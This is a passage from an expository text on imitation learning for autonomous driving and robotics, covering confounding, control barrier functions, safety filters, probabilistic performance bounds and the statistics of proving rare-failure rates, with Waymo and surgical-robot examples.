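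A copy can sometimes infer what it can't observe. If several cars pull over at once, there is probably an ambulance behind them. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, show that the best a copy can do is to average the expert's possible actions, given everything recorded so far. Plain cloning doesn't achieve this if the recorded actions also contain disturbances that the expert didn't intend:

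recorded action = intended action + disturbance

Suppose gusts of wind push a car to the right and also turn its wheels 1 degree to the right. The driver means to steer 2 degrees left, but the recorded angle is only 1 degree left. If most drifts in the data come from gusts, the imitating controller learns to correct drifts only half as strongly as the driver intended. More data doesn't remove this error, because recent drift is correlated with the current gust.

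Shao and colleagues correct for the error by using older history. If no gust lasts longer than five seconds, what happened more than five seconds ago carries no information about the current gust. They therefore look for a policy whose errors average to zero given only that older history. The method requires the disturbance to add to the intended action and to die out within a known time. The longer the disturbance lasts, the less can be inferred about the present situation from the older history, and the less precise the method becomes.

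The most reliable remedy for missing information is to collect data that includes it. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives the example of an imitator that can't see the speed limit and therefore can't match the demonstrator exactly. Bansal and colleagues drew the speed limits into their network's input. When nobody can add the missing sensor, an explicit rule can reduce the danger. For example, a rule could make a car that can't detect brake lights keep a longer distance from the car ahead.

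### Copying the driver's faults

Even a complete recording would include the driver's faults. People speed, get tired and roll through stop signs, and training a network to match them does nothing to filter out these faults.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* also gives a simple version of this problem. A driver takes the action that keeps a larger distance from the car ahead 90% of the time, and operating errors account for the other 10%. If each larger distance earns a point, the driver averages 0.9, and so does a copy that chooses each action as often as the driver did. The recordings alone don't show that the 10% were errors, because intended actions and mistakes are recorded the same way. If an engineer adds that more distance is better, even without saying by how much, the best policy is to keep the larger distance every time, which averages 1 and so surpasses the driver's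 0.9.

A copy that always takes the driver's most common action would also remove the 10%, without any rule. But this works only for uncommon faults. If 60% of the recorded drivers exceed the limit on some road, the copy will exceed it every time. More recordings of the same drivers would only make the copy match their habits more closely.

The right remedy depends on the fault. Fatigue calls for different data, because nobody can write a rule that corrects a tired driver's late braking to match a rested driver's. Engineers can record rested drivers or discard the last hours of long shifts. Fatigue is also a hidden confounder, because road-facing cameras don't record it. A policy trained on their footage can't separate the driver's late reactions from the normal ones, so it learns a mixture of both.

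A stated rule addresses speeding more directly, because the law already sets limits and a map can supply the one for each road. Bansal and colleagues suggest a way to apply such a rule without retraining, but report no test of it. Their network gives a probability to each possible position of the car 0.2 seconds ahead. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 2.8 metres in that time, so if that is the limit, a program could delete every position farther away and choose among the rest.

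Other rules are harder to enforce so strictly. A program that deleted every path across a solid line would leave the car stuck behind a broken-down lorry, even though the recorded drivers would sensibly have crossed the line to pass it.

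## Proofs and run-time checks for a copied controller

A program that deletes every action above the speed limit enforces its rule at every moment of a drive. The guarantees for cloning don't do this, because they limit only how far a copy falls short of the expert on average. Engineers can seek three different promises about a copied controller:

- The copy does nearly as well as the expert. The guarantees for cloning and DAgger make this promise for any reward with a bounded total. A faithful copy of a reckless driver also keeps it.
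- The car never leaves a safe set, which contains the states that a designer has declared acceptable. This promise covers every moment of every drive, but a car that never sets off keeps it too.
- The loss stays below a stated limit, with a stated confidence. For example, a robot fails to lift at most 7% of the mugs it meets, and the method behind that figure produces a wrong limit at most 1% of the time.

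No promise implies another, and the proofs behind them need different information.

### The gap minus the stopping distance

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. The gap is d metres, the speed is v metres per second, and full braking takes b metres per second off the speed every second. The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so its margin is

h = d − v²/(2b)

(This h has nothing to do with the decision number h used earlier.) The safe set consists of all states in which h is at least 0. Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, call a system safe if it can never leave such a set after starting inside it. A control barrier function is a function like h that makes this provable. In every safe state, at least one available action must satisfy

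rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

where k is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the obstacle h is large, so it may fall quickly. When h reaches 0 it may not fall at all, so the car can't cross the boundary.

If u is the car's acceleration, with negative values for braking, h changes at a rate of −v × (1 + u/b). The condition then becomes a limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ b × (k × h/v − 1)

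At 14 metres per second, or about 50 kilometres an hour, with b = 7 and k = 0.5, the limit works out as follows:

| Gap | Stopping distance | h | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 m | 14 m | 28 m | Hold its speed but not accelerate |
| 28 m | 14 m | 14 m | Brake at 3.5 m/s² or harder |
| 14 m | 14 m | 0 m | Brake fully, at 7 m/s² |

A smaller k makes the car brake earlier and more gently. With k = 0.25, it would have to start slowing down at 70 metres instead of 42.

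The gap alone would not work as h, because it is still positive when a car is one metre from the obstacle at 50 kilometres an hour, even though braking can no longer prevent a collision. The designer therefore has to know how the car moves as well as what it must avoid.

### An expert that leaves room for copying errors

Even if the expert driver satisfies this condition, a copy may not. Suppose the copy sometimes brakes 0.7 m/s² less than the expert would. At speeds up to 14 m/s, this makes h fall up to 1.4 m/s faster than under the expert. If the expert only just meets the condition, h can drop to −1.4/0.5 = −2.8 m under the copy, and the car hits the obstacle.

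An expert who drives as if the obstacle were 2.8 metres closer leaves enough room for this error. The car must also be able to brake at 7.7 m/s², so that a copy braking 0.7 m/s² too gently still achieves the 7 m/s² used to calculate the stopping distance.

Cosner and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for a network that works from camera images. If the expert's margins are large enough, the copy keeps the system within

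h ≥ −(L × r + M)² / (2 × k × φ)

M is the largest copying error at the recorded states, and L limits how fast the copy's action can change from one state to the next. The distance r combines the largest gap between recorded states on the boundary with a small allowance for crossing it. The number φ sets the expert's margin against errors in the action. Doubling φ halves the possible overrun, and halving both M and r cuts it to a quarter.

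The horizon doesn't appear in this formula. Compounding errors may carry the copy far from the expert's path and make it a poor imitation, but it will stay in the safe set if it behaves nearly like the expert at the boundary. Competent drivers rarely go near the boundary, so ordinary recordings contain little of the data the proof requires. Cosner and colleagues instead used a program as the expert and recorded its actions on a grid of boundary states.

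Such a grid quickly becomes impractical. The position and heading of one car are three quantities, so the boundary has two dimensions, and a grid with 100 points in each dimension needs 10,000 recordings. Including the position and velocity of one other car adds four quantities and raises the number of recordings to a trillion.

In simulation, the copied controllers kept a pendulum within 45 degrees of upright and a car on an oval track. The pendulum's controller received the pendulum's speed and images from a camera facing it, while the car's controller received only the driver's view of the track. Neither system left its safe set, though most runs lasted only one second for the pendulum and three for the car. Cosner and colleagues acknowledge that the margins they gave the expert driver were probably much smaller than the proof requires. The tests suggest that the method works more widely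 than the theorem shows, but they do not confirm that anyone can meet the theorem's conditions on a real car.

### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter can enforce the condition, so the copy doesn't have to satisfy it by itself. The filter checks each action the copy proposes and replaces any that breaks the condition with the closest action that satisfies it. At the 28-metre gap in the table, the filter replaces a proposal to hold speed with braking at 3.5 m/s², but leaves a proposal to brake at 5 m/s² unchanged. The car then stays inside the safe set however large the copying errors are. However, the filter needs values for the gap, the speed and the braking power while the car is driving.

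Other vehicles make this harder because they move. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) defines an action as safe if it leaves the car with at least one maneuver that avoids every collision, whatever the other drivers do within fixed limits on speed and acceleration. The filter looks for such a maneuver among emergency stops and simple evasive moves.

The filter checks a grid of accelerations because it can't check every possible one. Suppose one acceleration leaves at least 1.2 metres of clearance in the worst case, and the clearance changes by at most 4 metres for each 1 m/s² of difference. Every acceleration within 0.3 m/s² of it is then safe too. The filter moves unsafe proposals to the nearest part of the grid it has found safe. It also stores the maneuver that made the last action safe and carries it out if the next check finds no safe part.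 A car that starts with a safe maneuver therefore has one until the end of the period the calculation covers.

Adding a filter after training takes less computation than training with it and is just as safe, but Geiger and Straehle prove that it can make the imitation much worse. In their example, a copied controller occasionally gets dangerously close to the car ahead but has learned to recover. A filter added later blocks the close approach, and the only safe action left is to move onto the shoulder. The filter has caused a new distribution shift by moving the controller somewhere it never went in training, so the controller stays there for the rest of the drive.

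Let ε measure how differently the copy and the expert divide their time among states and actions, and suppose each step can lose at most one point. If the copy practiced with the filter in place, the imitation gap is at most

2 × ε × H

With a filter added afterwards, the gap can be as large as a constant times ε × H², up to the full score for the drive. For 6,000 decisions and ε = 1/100,000, the first formula gives 0.12 points, while ε × H² is 360. The proof assumes that the expert always drives safely and that the filter never changes an action the expert would take.

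Geiger and Straehle tested this on about 1,500 highway recordings of some 20 seconds each. Copies without a filter crashed or left the road in 11–22% of runs, even though some had trained with a penalty for collisions. Filtered copies never did, whether the filter was added before or after training, but their paths were roughly 30% farther from the recorded ones than those of plain adversarial imitation. Training with the filter brought the paths at most about 3% closer to the recorded ones than adding it later, so there was little sign of the theorem's worst case. That may be because the comparison covered only four seconds of driving, while the theorem is about long drives.

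The other vehicles in these tests replayed their recorded movements without responding to the copy. The researchers also removed each vehicle once it was behind the car, reasoning that the car isn't to blame if someone drives into it from behind. The zero-crash result therefore doesn't cover rear-end collisions that a copy might cause by braking suddenly.

Filters can also stop a machine from doing its job. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, point out that a filter can turn a controller that reliably reaches its target into one that circles forever or stops in the wrong place. For example, if the target lies directly behind a round obstacle, the filter may keep cancelling the controller's push forward. Adjusting the controller and filter together removed such stopping points in their tests, but their method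 covers only linear systems with linear controllers. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter prevented a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also prevented it from lifting the bag.

### A second layer for wind and model errors

A filter predicts the effect of an action with a model of the vehicle, and wind or worn brakes can make the model wrong. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, handle copying errors and model errors in separate layers. They measure the imitation gap as a distance between paths instead of a loss of reward, and split it in two:

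total gap ≤ (copy's path in the model to expert's path in the model) + (copy's real path to copy's path in the model)

If the copy stays within 10 centimetres of the expert in the model, and wind moves the real car at most 20 centimetres from its position in the model, the real car stays within 30 centimetres of the expert's position in the model.

To reduce the copying part, training matches both the expert's action and how that action changes with the state. The copy had to guess this response in the earlier example of two systems with identical recordings. Recorded actions alone don't reveal it, so it has to come from a model of the expert's policy.

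To reduce the part due to model errors, a low-level controller continually predicts where the vehicle should be and compares this with where it is. If the model predicts no sideways movement and the vehicle has moved 2 centimetres to the right, the controller treats the difference as the effect of an outside force and steers against it. This controller needs no training data.

The resulting limit depends on several assumptions:

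- Engineers know how large the unmodelled forces and random disturbances can get.
- Under the expert's control, any two runs of the modelled system converge at a known rate.
- The actions of both the expert and the copy change smoothly with the state, within known limits.
- The model is accurate on the expert's recorded runs.

An attentive driver keeping to a lane roughly satisfies the assumption that runs that start close together converge. The assumption fails when drivers may pass an obstacle on either side, because two cars that start almost together can end up on opposite sides of it.

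Requiring more certainty also raises the limit on the copying part far more than the limit on the model errors. The limit on the copying part grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails to hold. Tightening δ from 1% to one in 18 million, roughly the rate of road deaths per drive, makes this limit about 180,000 times as large, while the limit on the model errors grows only about 13-fold. More demonstrations shrink the copying part, but offsetting the increase would take more than 180,000 times as many.

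Gahlawat and colleagues tested the design on a small simulated system with four quantities and 20 training runs. When unmodelled forces acted on the system, the copy alone became unstable, but the second layer kept it close to the expert. They describe the work as exploratory, and it is still far from showing that the design would work on a car in traffic.

### Limits that hold with a stated confidence

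Safe sets require a rule that defines what is safe. Brown and Niekum (2017) instead tried to bound a copy's loss under the expert's unknown reward, in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method draws many rewards that would plausibly explain the demonstrations and calculates how far the copy falls short of the best possible policy under each one. It then sorts these shortfalls and picks one of the largest. With 1,000 independent draws, we can be 95% confident that the 961st smallest shortfall is at least as large as the shortfall under 95% of the plausible rewards.

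On small navigation tasks, the limits calculated from a single demonstration averaged 0.94 and were correct in 98% of 200 trials. An older formula that allows for every possible reward would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach a limit of 0.94. The improvement comes from ignoring rewards that the demonstration makes unlikely.

In a driving test, the program saw one demonstration of 100 decisions by a driver who changed lanes at random but never hit anything. Brown and Niekum then asked it to rank three policies, and compared its limits with a worst-case calculation that uses only the features' averages:

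| Policy | Collisions | Limit from plausible rewards | Limit from feature averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

Feature averages rank the safe policy last because it used the lanes differently from the demonstrator. The plausible rewards rank all three policies correctly. But the safe policy's limit is only slightly lower than the limit for the policy that ignores other cars, so an engineer who accepted any limit under 1.1 would accept both.

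The confidence also depends on how reliable the program is set to treat the demonstrator as being. In one test the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. When Brown and Niekum set the reliability too high, the calculated limit was often below the true loss. Someone must also choose the features, which in this case were the lane and whether the car was in a collision. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) later extended the approach to video games with only images as input, mainly by ranking the demonstrations from worse to better. Rankings add information about what counts as good, and in some cases a program can produce them without a person.

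A copy may also do well where it trained and fail in a new place. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, limit this risk with PAC-Bayes theory, which takes its name from "probably approximately correct". Cloning first produces a whole range of policies, P₀. Trial and error in N simulated environments then narrows this range to a better one, P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

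average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the N environments + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far P has moved from P₀. The second term prevents the policies from simply memorizing the N environments, because heavy tuning makes it larger. Good demonstrations keep it small, since they put the starting range close to policies that work. With N = 500 and δ = 1%, this term is at least 9 percentage points even if the tuning changes nothing. Ren and colleagues used a somewhat tighter version in their experiments:

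| Task | Environments for tuning | Success after cloning | Guaranteed success | Success in new simulated environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting mugs | 500 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% |
| Pushing boxes (easier version) | 1,000 | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% |
| Crossing a furnished room | 1,000 | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% |

These guarantees are close to the observed results, which is unusual for neural networks. A real robot arm then lifted mugs in 74 of 75 attempts. In three series of 15 attempts each, it pushed boxes to the target 12, 13 and 14 times, so two series fell below the guaranteed 88.8%. Ren and colleagues suspect imperfect depth images and small differences between the simulated and real arms. Chance could also explain the shortfall, since the combined success rate was 86.7% (39 of 45). The formula covers only new environments from the same source as the training ones, so a guarantee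 for a controller trained in simulation doesn't extend to a laboratory.

The method also needs a cost function. For the mugs, the cost was 0 for lifting a mug by 10 centimetres without touching it with the palm, and 1 otherwise. This is much simpler than a driving reward, but the method's guarantees are far weaker than a car needs. Even with the tighter formula and no tuning, bounding the failure rate at one in 18 million would take more than 200 million environments without a failure.

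### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's cars carry both a learned driver and a separate check on it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an onboard validation layer that verifies the paths its generative model produces. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer compares every proposed path with physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

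The company argues that the layer is needed because it is hard to tell how a single network that maps pixels to steering reaches its decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, adds that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, still hallucinate.

This layer resembles a safety filter, but Waymo also describes it as AI-based, with techniques from reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A theorem about barrier functions wouldn't automatically cover such a system, because its learned parts can also make errors. Waymo's description gives no proof or error rate for the layer, so outsiders have to judge it mostly by the cars' record on the road.

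### Is a safe set easier to write than a reward?

Every method with a proof replaces the missing reward with some other statement about the task or the world:

| Method | What someone specifies | What someone must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an expert with a safety margin | The safe set | The car's dynamics, the largest copying error, how smooth the copy is |
| Safety filter | The safe set | The car's dynamics, limits on what other drivers do |
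| Two-layer design | How far the car may stray from the expert's path | The largest unmodelled force, how fast errors shrink |
| Limits from inferred rewards | The features | The effects of actions, how reliable the expert is |
| PAC-Bayes | A cost for each attempt | That new environments come from the same source |

A safe set is easier to write than a reward in one important way, because it doesn't have to balance safety against anything else. Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined ranked a crash above staying parked. A safe set can't do this, because no amount of progress compensates for leaving it. It also doesn't need to describe good driving, since the demonstrations can supply the route, speed and courtesy. The safe set only has to exclude the worst outcomes.

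The designer must again balance caution against progress to make the set usable. A rule of never colliding would keep the car parked, because another driver could always hit it on purpose. Geiger and Straehle note that if they had allowed for hostile drivers behind the car, most of their starting situations might already have counted as unsafe. They therefore left those drivers out, which is a decision about who is responsible for a crash. The limits on the other drivers' acceleration and the choice of k involve the same trade-off.

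A correct rule can still fail if its braking model is wrong. On a wet road the brakes may slow the car at only 3.5 m/s² instead of 7, which doubles the stopping distance at 50 km/h to 28 metres. A car that starts braking fully 14 metres from an obstacle would then hit it at about 36 km/h. Engineers could always assume a wet road, but on a dry one the car would leave an unnecessarily long gap, and other drivers would cut into it.

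Collisions are also easier to define than rules about giving way or solid lines, because collisions are physical events and those rules depend on context. A safe set has no natural place for exceptions to such rules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who found explicit driving code easier to debug but "codifying human values" really difficult. Tesla then replaced that code with a single learned system. His experience is a good reason not to write all of driving as rules, but only a weak reason to avoid a few rules about distance and speed.

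### When perception is wrong

A filter calculates h from sensor readings. If the sensors overstate the gap by up to 3 metres, the designer can subtract 3 metres from every gap reading. Errors in speed matter too. A car that measures its speed as 13 metres per second when it is doing 14 underestimates its stopping distance by almost 2 metres. Margins can absorb such errors if the designer knows how large they can be.

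Proofs and run-time checks don't help if the system misses a pedestrian altogether. A separate filter that relies on the same detections as the copied controller treats the road as empty and approves every action the controller proposes, so it adds no protection. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar partly because each can detect things the others miss, such as a vehicle in fog that a camera can't see.

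The proofs mostly avoid this problem by assumption. Cosner and colleagues assume that each state always produces the same image and that the image changes smoothly as the state changes. A child who steps out from behind a parked van violates the second assumption, because the image changes abruptly. Cosner and colleagues also assume that the expert knows the true state. That expert would slow down for a child hidden behind the van, but the copy can't learn to do so from images that look the same with and without the child.

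In *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) regard filters that work directly from images as an outstanding challenge. They instead use the filter's idea during training, when a simulator can supply the true state. A second network estimates how likely each state is to be safe, and training penalizes the copy for actions that lead to states unlikely to be safe. That network learns from examples of both safe and unsafe states. Every state in a successful run must have been safe. States in a failed run are harder to classify, because a car that crashed may have been safe ten seconds earlier, so the program discards any that lie among known safe states. In simulated racing, the copies kept within the limits better than plain clones. But nothing checks their actions while they drive, so the method lacks the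 guarantee that a filter provides.

A designer can also extend the rule to what the sensors can't see by assuming that someone is about to step out of every hidden space. Braking at 7 m/s² with no reaction time, a car can stop within 10 metres from 43 km/h, but within 2 metres only from 19 km/h. A filter with this rule would therefore slow the car to 19 km/h or less beside every parked van that could hide someone 2 metres ahead. Drivers commonly pass such vans faster and accept a small risk that a child will run out. Geiger and Straehle leave it to society to decide how much of that risk a machine may take.

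## What testing can show about rare failures

The proofs in the previous section no longer hold if the sensors miss a pedestrian. Testing the complete car covers such errors, because a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision that testers can count. Testers need a definition of failure, but not a safe set or a model of how the car moves. They also have to let the policy drive, because a model that predicts recorded paths well may still drive badly. ChauffeurNet's copying-only model predicted those paths better than the final model but drove much worse.

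Suppose a machine fails in a share p of all trials. If the trials are independent, the probability that it gets through n of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A high failure rate makes a clean record very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would give the record less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

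When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 1%. If testers applied the rule in many tests, the limit would fall below the true failure rate in at most 5% of them. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If one of the n trials fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

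When failures are fairly common, trials alone can bound the failure rate as tightly as a sophisticated proof. The robot arm in the previous section lifted mugs in 74 of 75 real attempts. If those attempts were independent, the exact version of this calculation gives an upper bound of 6.2% on its failure rate. The PAC-Bayes bound was 7% and covered only simulated mugs.

### Eight gallbladders

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, used imitation learning to train a surgical robot for part of a gallbladder removal. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on each of two tubes (usually a duct and an artery) and cuts each tube between the clips. One network chooses the next step and writes it as a short English instruction, which a second network turns into movement. The first network can also output a correction, such as moving the right arm further right.

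The training data came from 34 pig gallbladders already removed from the animals. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that two research assistants trained by a surgical resident recorded more than 18,000 short demonstrations. In over a quarter of these, they started with the instruments in the wrong place so that the robot could learn to recover.

The robot then completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had never seen. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. Kim and colleagues report that it worked without human intervention, but *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains that people still loaded the clips and changed the tools.

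Eight successes in eight attempts is an impressive result for a task this long, but it is weak evidence about safety. With so few trials, the shortcut 3/n is inaccurate, and the exact limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31

A robot that fails in 31% of procedures still has a 5% chance of eight successes in a row. Counting steps instead of procedures doesn't help. The robot completed 8 × 17 = 136 steps without failure, so the same 5% threshold gives an upper limit of 2.2% on the failure rate per step, if the steps are independent. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a 17-step procedure is 1 − (1 − 0.022)¹⁷, or about 31%.

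The robot would need to complete about 3,000 procedures without a failure to support the claim that it fails less than once in 1,000. Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, so even that rate would allow 750 failures annually.

The limit also applies only to procedures like the ones in the test. Tissue outside the body doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing, and nobody can discover two days later that a clip has leaked. Hansen and colleagues left about 10% of tissues out of their data set because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. Suppose a robot failed on every gallbladder with abnormal anatomy and succeeded on all the others. Tests on tissue selected in the same way would show no failures, but if these abnormalities were equally common in patients, about one operation in ten would fail.

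A few successes in a small test can show that a robot is able to do a task, but not how rarely it fails. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), for example, evaluates several policies that help a surgeon by following the suture, and concludes that such assistance is feasible.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Driving requires far more trials because deaths are rare. American roads have about one death per 18 million ten-minute drives, so by the rule of three, a test needs 54 million drives, or 270 million miles, without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million miles from the 2013 death rate. They found that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, had 55 cars at the time,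 which had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

Driving this distance without a death would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Showing that they are safer takes many more miles. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. A count of independent rare events typically varies by about its square root, so the cars' count could easily be 10 higher or lower. The difference of 25 deaths is about 2.5 times that variation.

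Kalra and Paddock chose this distance to limit two kinds of error. A margin of 1.64 times the variation keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer at 5%. Adding another 0.84 times the variation gives cars that are 20% safer an 80% chance of passing the test. If the cars were only 5% safer, the same test would take 215 billion miles.

Less serious events need less driving because they happen more often:

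| What testers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they treat the human rate as exactly known and constant. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars' death rate was acceptably low before they went on sale. They recommended pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

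### Waymo's record

A decade later, Waymo has covered the shortest of these distances for deaths, having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If nobody had died in a crash involving its cars, that would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the national rate. A single death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi service, because it includes motorcycles and country roads.

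The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 1,025 crashes for human drivers and 185 for the cars. A count of 185 typically varies by about 14 by chance, so luck cannot explain the difference. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious or worse injuries. Deaths have very likely fallen too, but this assumes the software has no rare fault that is unusually likely to kill.

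An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general picture. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, however, the cars crashed more often than people did.

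Waymo's record is good evidence about Waymo's cars, but it can't show how safe imitation is by itself. The cars also rely on lidar, radar, detailed maps and the validation layer, and Waymo uses reinforcement learning in simulation. The Waymo Critic, a separate program, searches millions of road miles each week and tens of billions of simulated miles for bad driving. Its criteria include safety, traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking, much like the terms of a hand-written reward. To measure how much imitation contributes, Waymo would have to drive otherwise identical cars without these additions, which would be hard to justify on public roads.

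### Driving into a work zone

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to get past a traffic break, in which police hold back the cars behind them. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including those outside California.

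The regulator's finding and the 82% reduction can both be right. A car that enters a work zone without hitting anything adds no crash to the record, even if a worker has to jump out of its way. An earlier edition of Waymo's comparison used human crash rates for surface streets, so it was not designed to compare the cars with human drivers on freeways.

Even when such an error causes crashes, they may barely change the average. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a car encounters a freeway closure once every 100,000 miles and wrongly enters one in ten. Over 270 million miles, the fleet would encounter 2,700 closures and enter 270. If one entry in 50 injured someone, the error would add five or six injury crashes. That would change the overall reduction by only about half a percentage point, although a policy that enters one closure in ten is plainly unacceptable.

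For this failure, the n in the rule of three is the number of closures, not miles, so it takes 300 closures without a wrong entry to put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Discovering a fault can take much less evidence. One clear video of a car passing a police traffic break shows that the policy can do it, however many ordinary miles it has driven.

### Updates, new places and shared conditions

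The rule of three assumes that the policy stays the same throughout the test and afterwards, but developers keep changing their policies, often to fix faults that testing has found. If a new version drives 20 million miles without a death before it is replaced, that record alone only bounds its death rate at 15 per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the human rate. Engineers can add the miles driven by earlier versions if they assume that no update made the cars more dangerous. That assumption is often reasonable for a small change, but retraining a neural network can alter its behavior in situations unrelated to the fault the engineers wanted to fix.

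Test conditions must also match the conditions of use. If a car fails in 0.1% of ordinary drives and 20% of drives with a work zone, and 1% of drives have a work zone, its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%

In a city where 10% of drives have a work zone, the same car with the same policy fails in 2.1% of drives. Testers can recalculate the average failure rate for the new city if they know how common work zones are there and have tested enough drives with and without them. They can't do this for a situation that never came up in the old city.

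Large totals can also hide poor results in a new city. Austin accounted for 21 million of Waymo's 271 million miles. If human crash rates were similar everywhere, and Waymo's crash rate were 82% below the human rate in the other cities but equal to it in Austin, the combined reduction would still be 76%.

Trials that share conditions provide less information than their number suggests. Suppose testers simulate 1,000 drives, 100 at each of ten junctions. A policy that misreads one junction will probably fail there again and again, while 100 successes at another junction say little about junctions elsewhere. If m trials share each junction and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, n trials are worth roughly

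n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 drives are worth about 92, and a clean record limits the failure rate to about 3.3% instead of 0.3%. Since testers rarely know ρ, the cautious choice is to treat each junction as a single trial. On the road, many cars may meet the same closure or storm on the same night, so their records overlap in the same way.

### Choosing between robot policies

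Robotics researchers often want to know which of two policies is better, and finding out also takes more trials than they usually run. In the pill-bottle test described earlier, the two policies succeeded in 18 and 15 of 20 attempts. By Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 40% of the time. If the true success rates were 90% and 75%, the researchers would need about 100 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

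Testers can sometimes compare two policies in fewer attempts by starting both from the same arrangements of objects. Only the arrangements where one policy succeeds and the other fails help to rank them. If there are five of these, and the policies are equally good, the chance that a particular policy succeeds in all five is 1 in 32.

Choosing the best of many versions creates another problem. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a surgical robot, each with a true failure rate of 31%, and tests each on eight fresh gallbladders. Any one version has a 5% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one gets it is

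1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The team could then publish eight successes in eight attempts for a robot that fails almost a third of the time. They can avoid this by choosing a version first and then testing it on new tissue.

Stopping a test as soon as the results look good causes a similar error, because it gives the policy many chances to pass by luck. A sequential test lets the team check the results after every attempt without this problem. Suppose the team wants to show that a robot fails less than 10% of the time and hopes that the true rate is about 2%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each attempt:

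- After a success, it multiplies the score by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09.
- After a failure, it multiplies the score by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.

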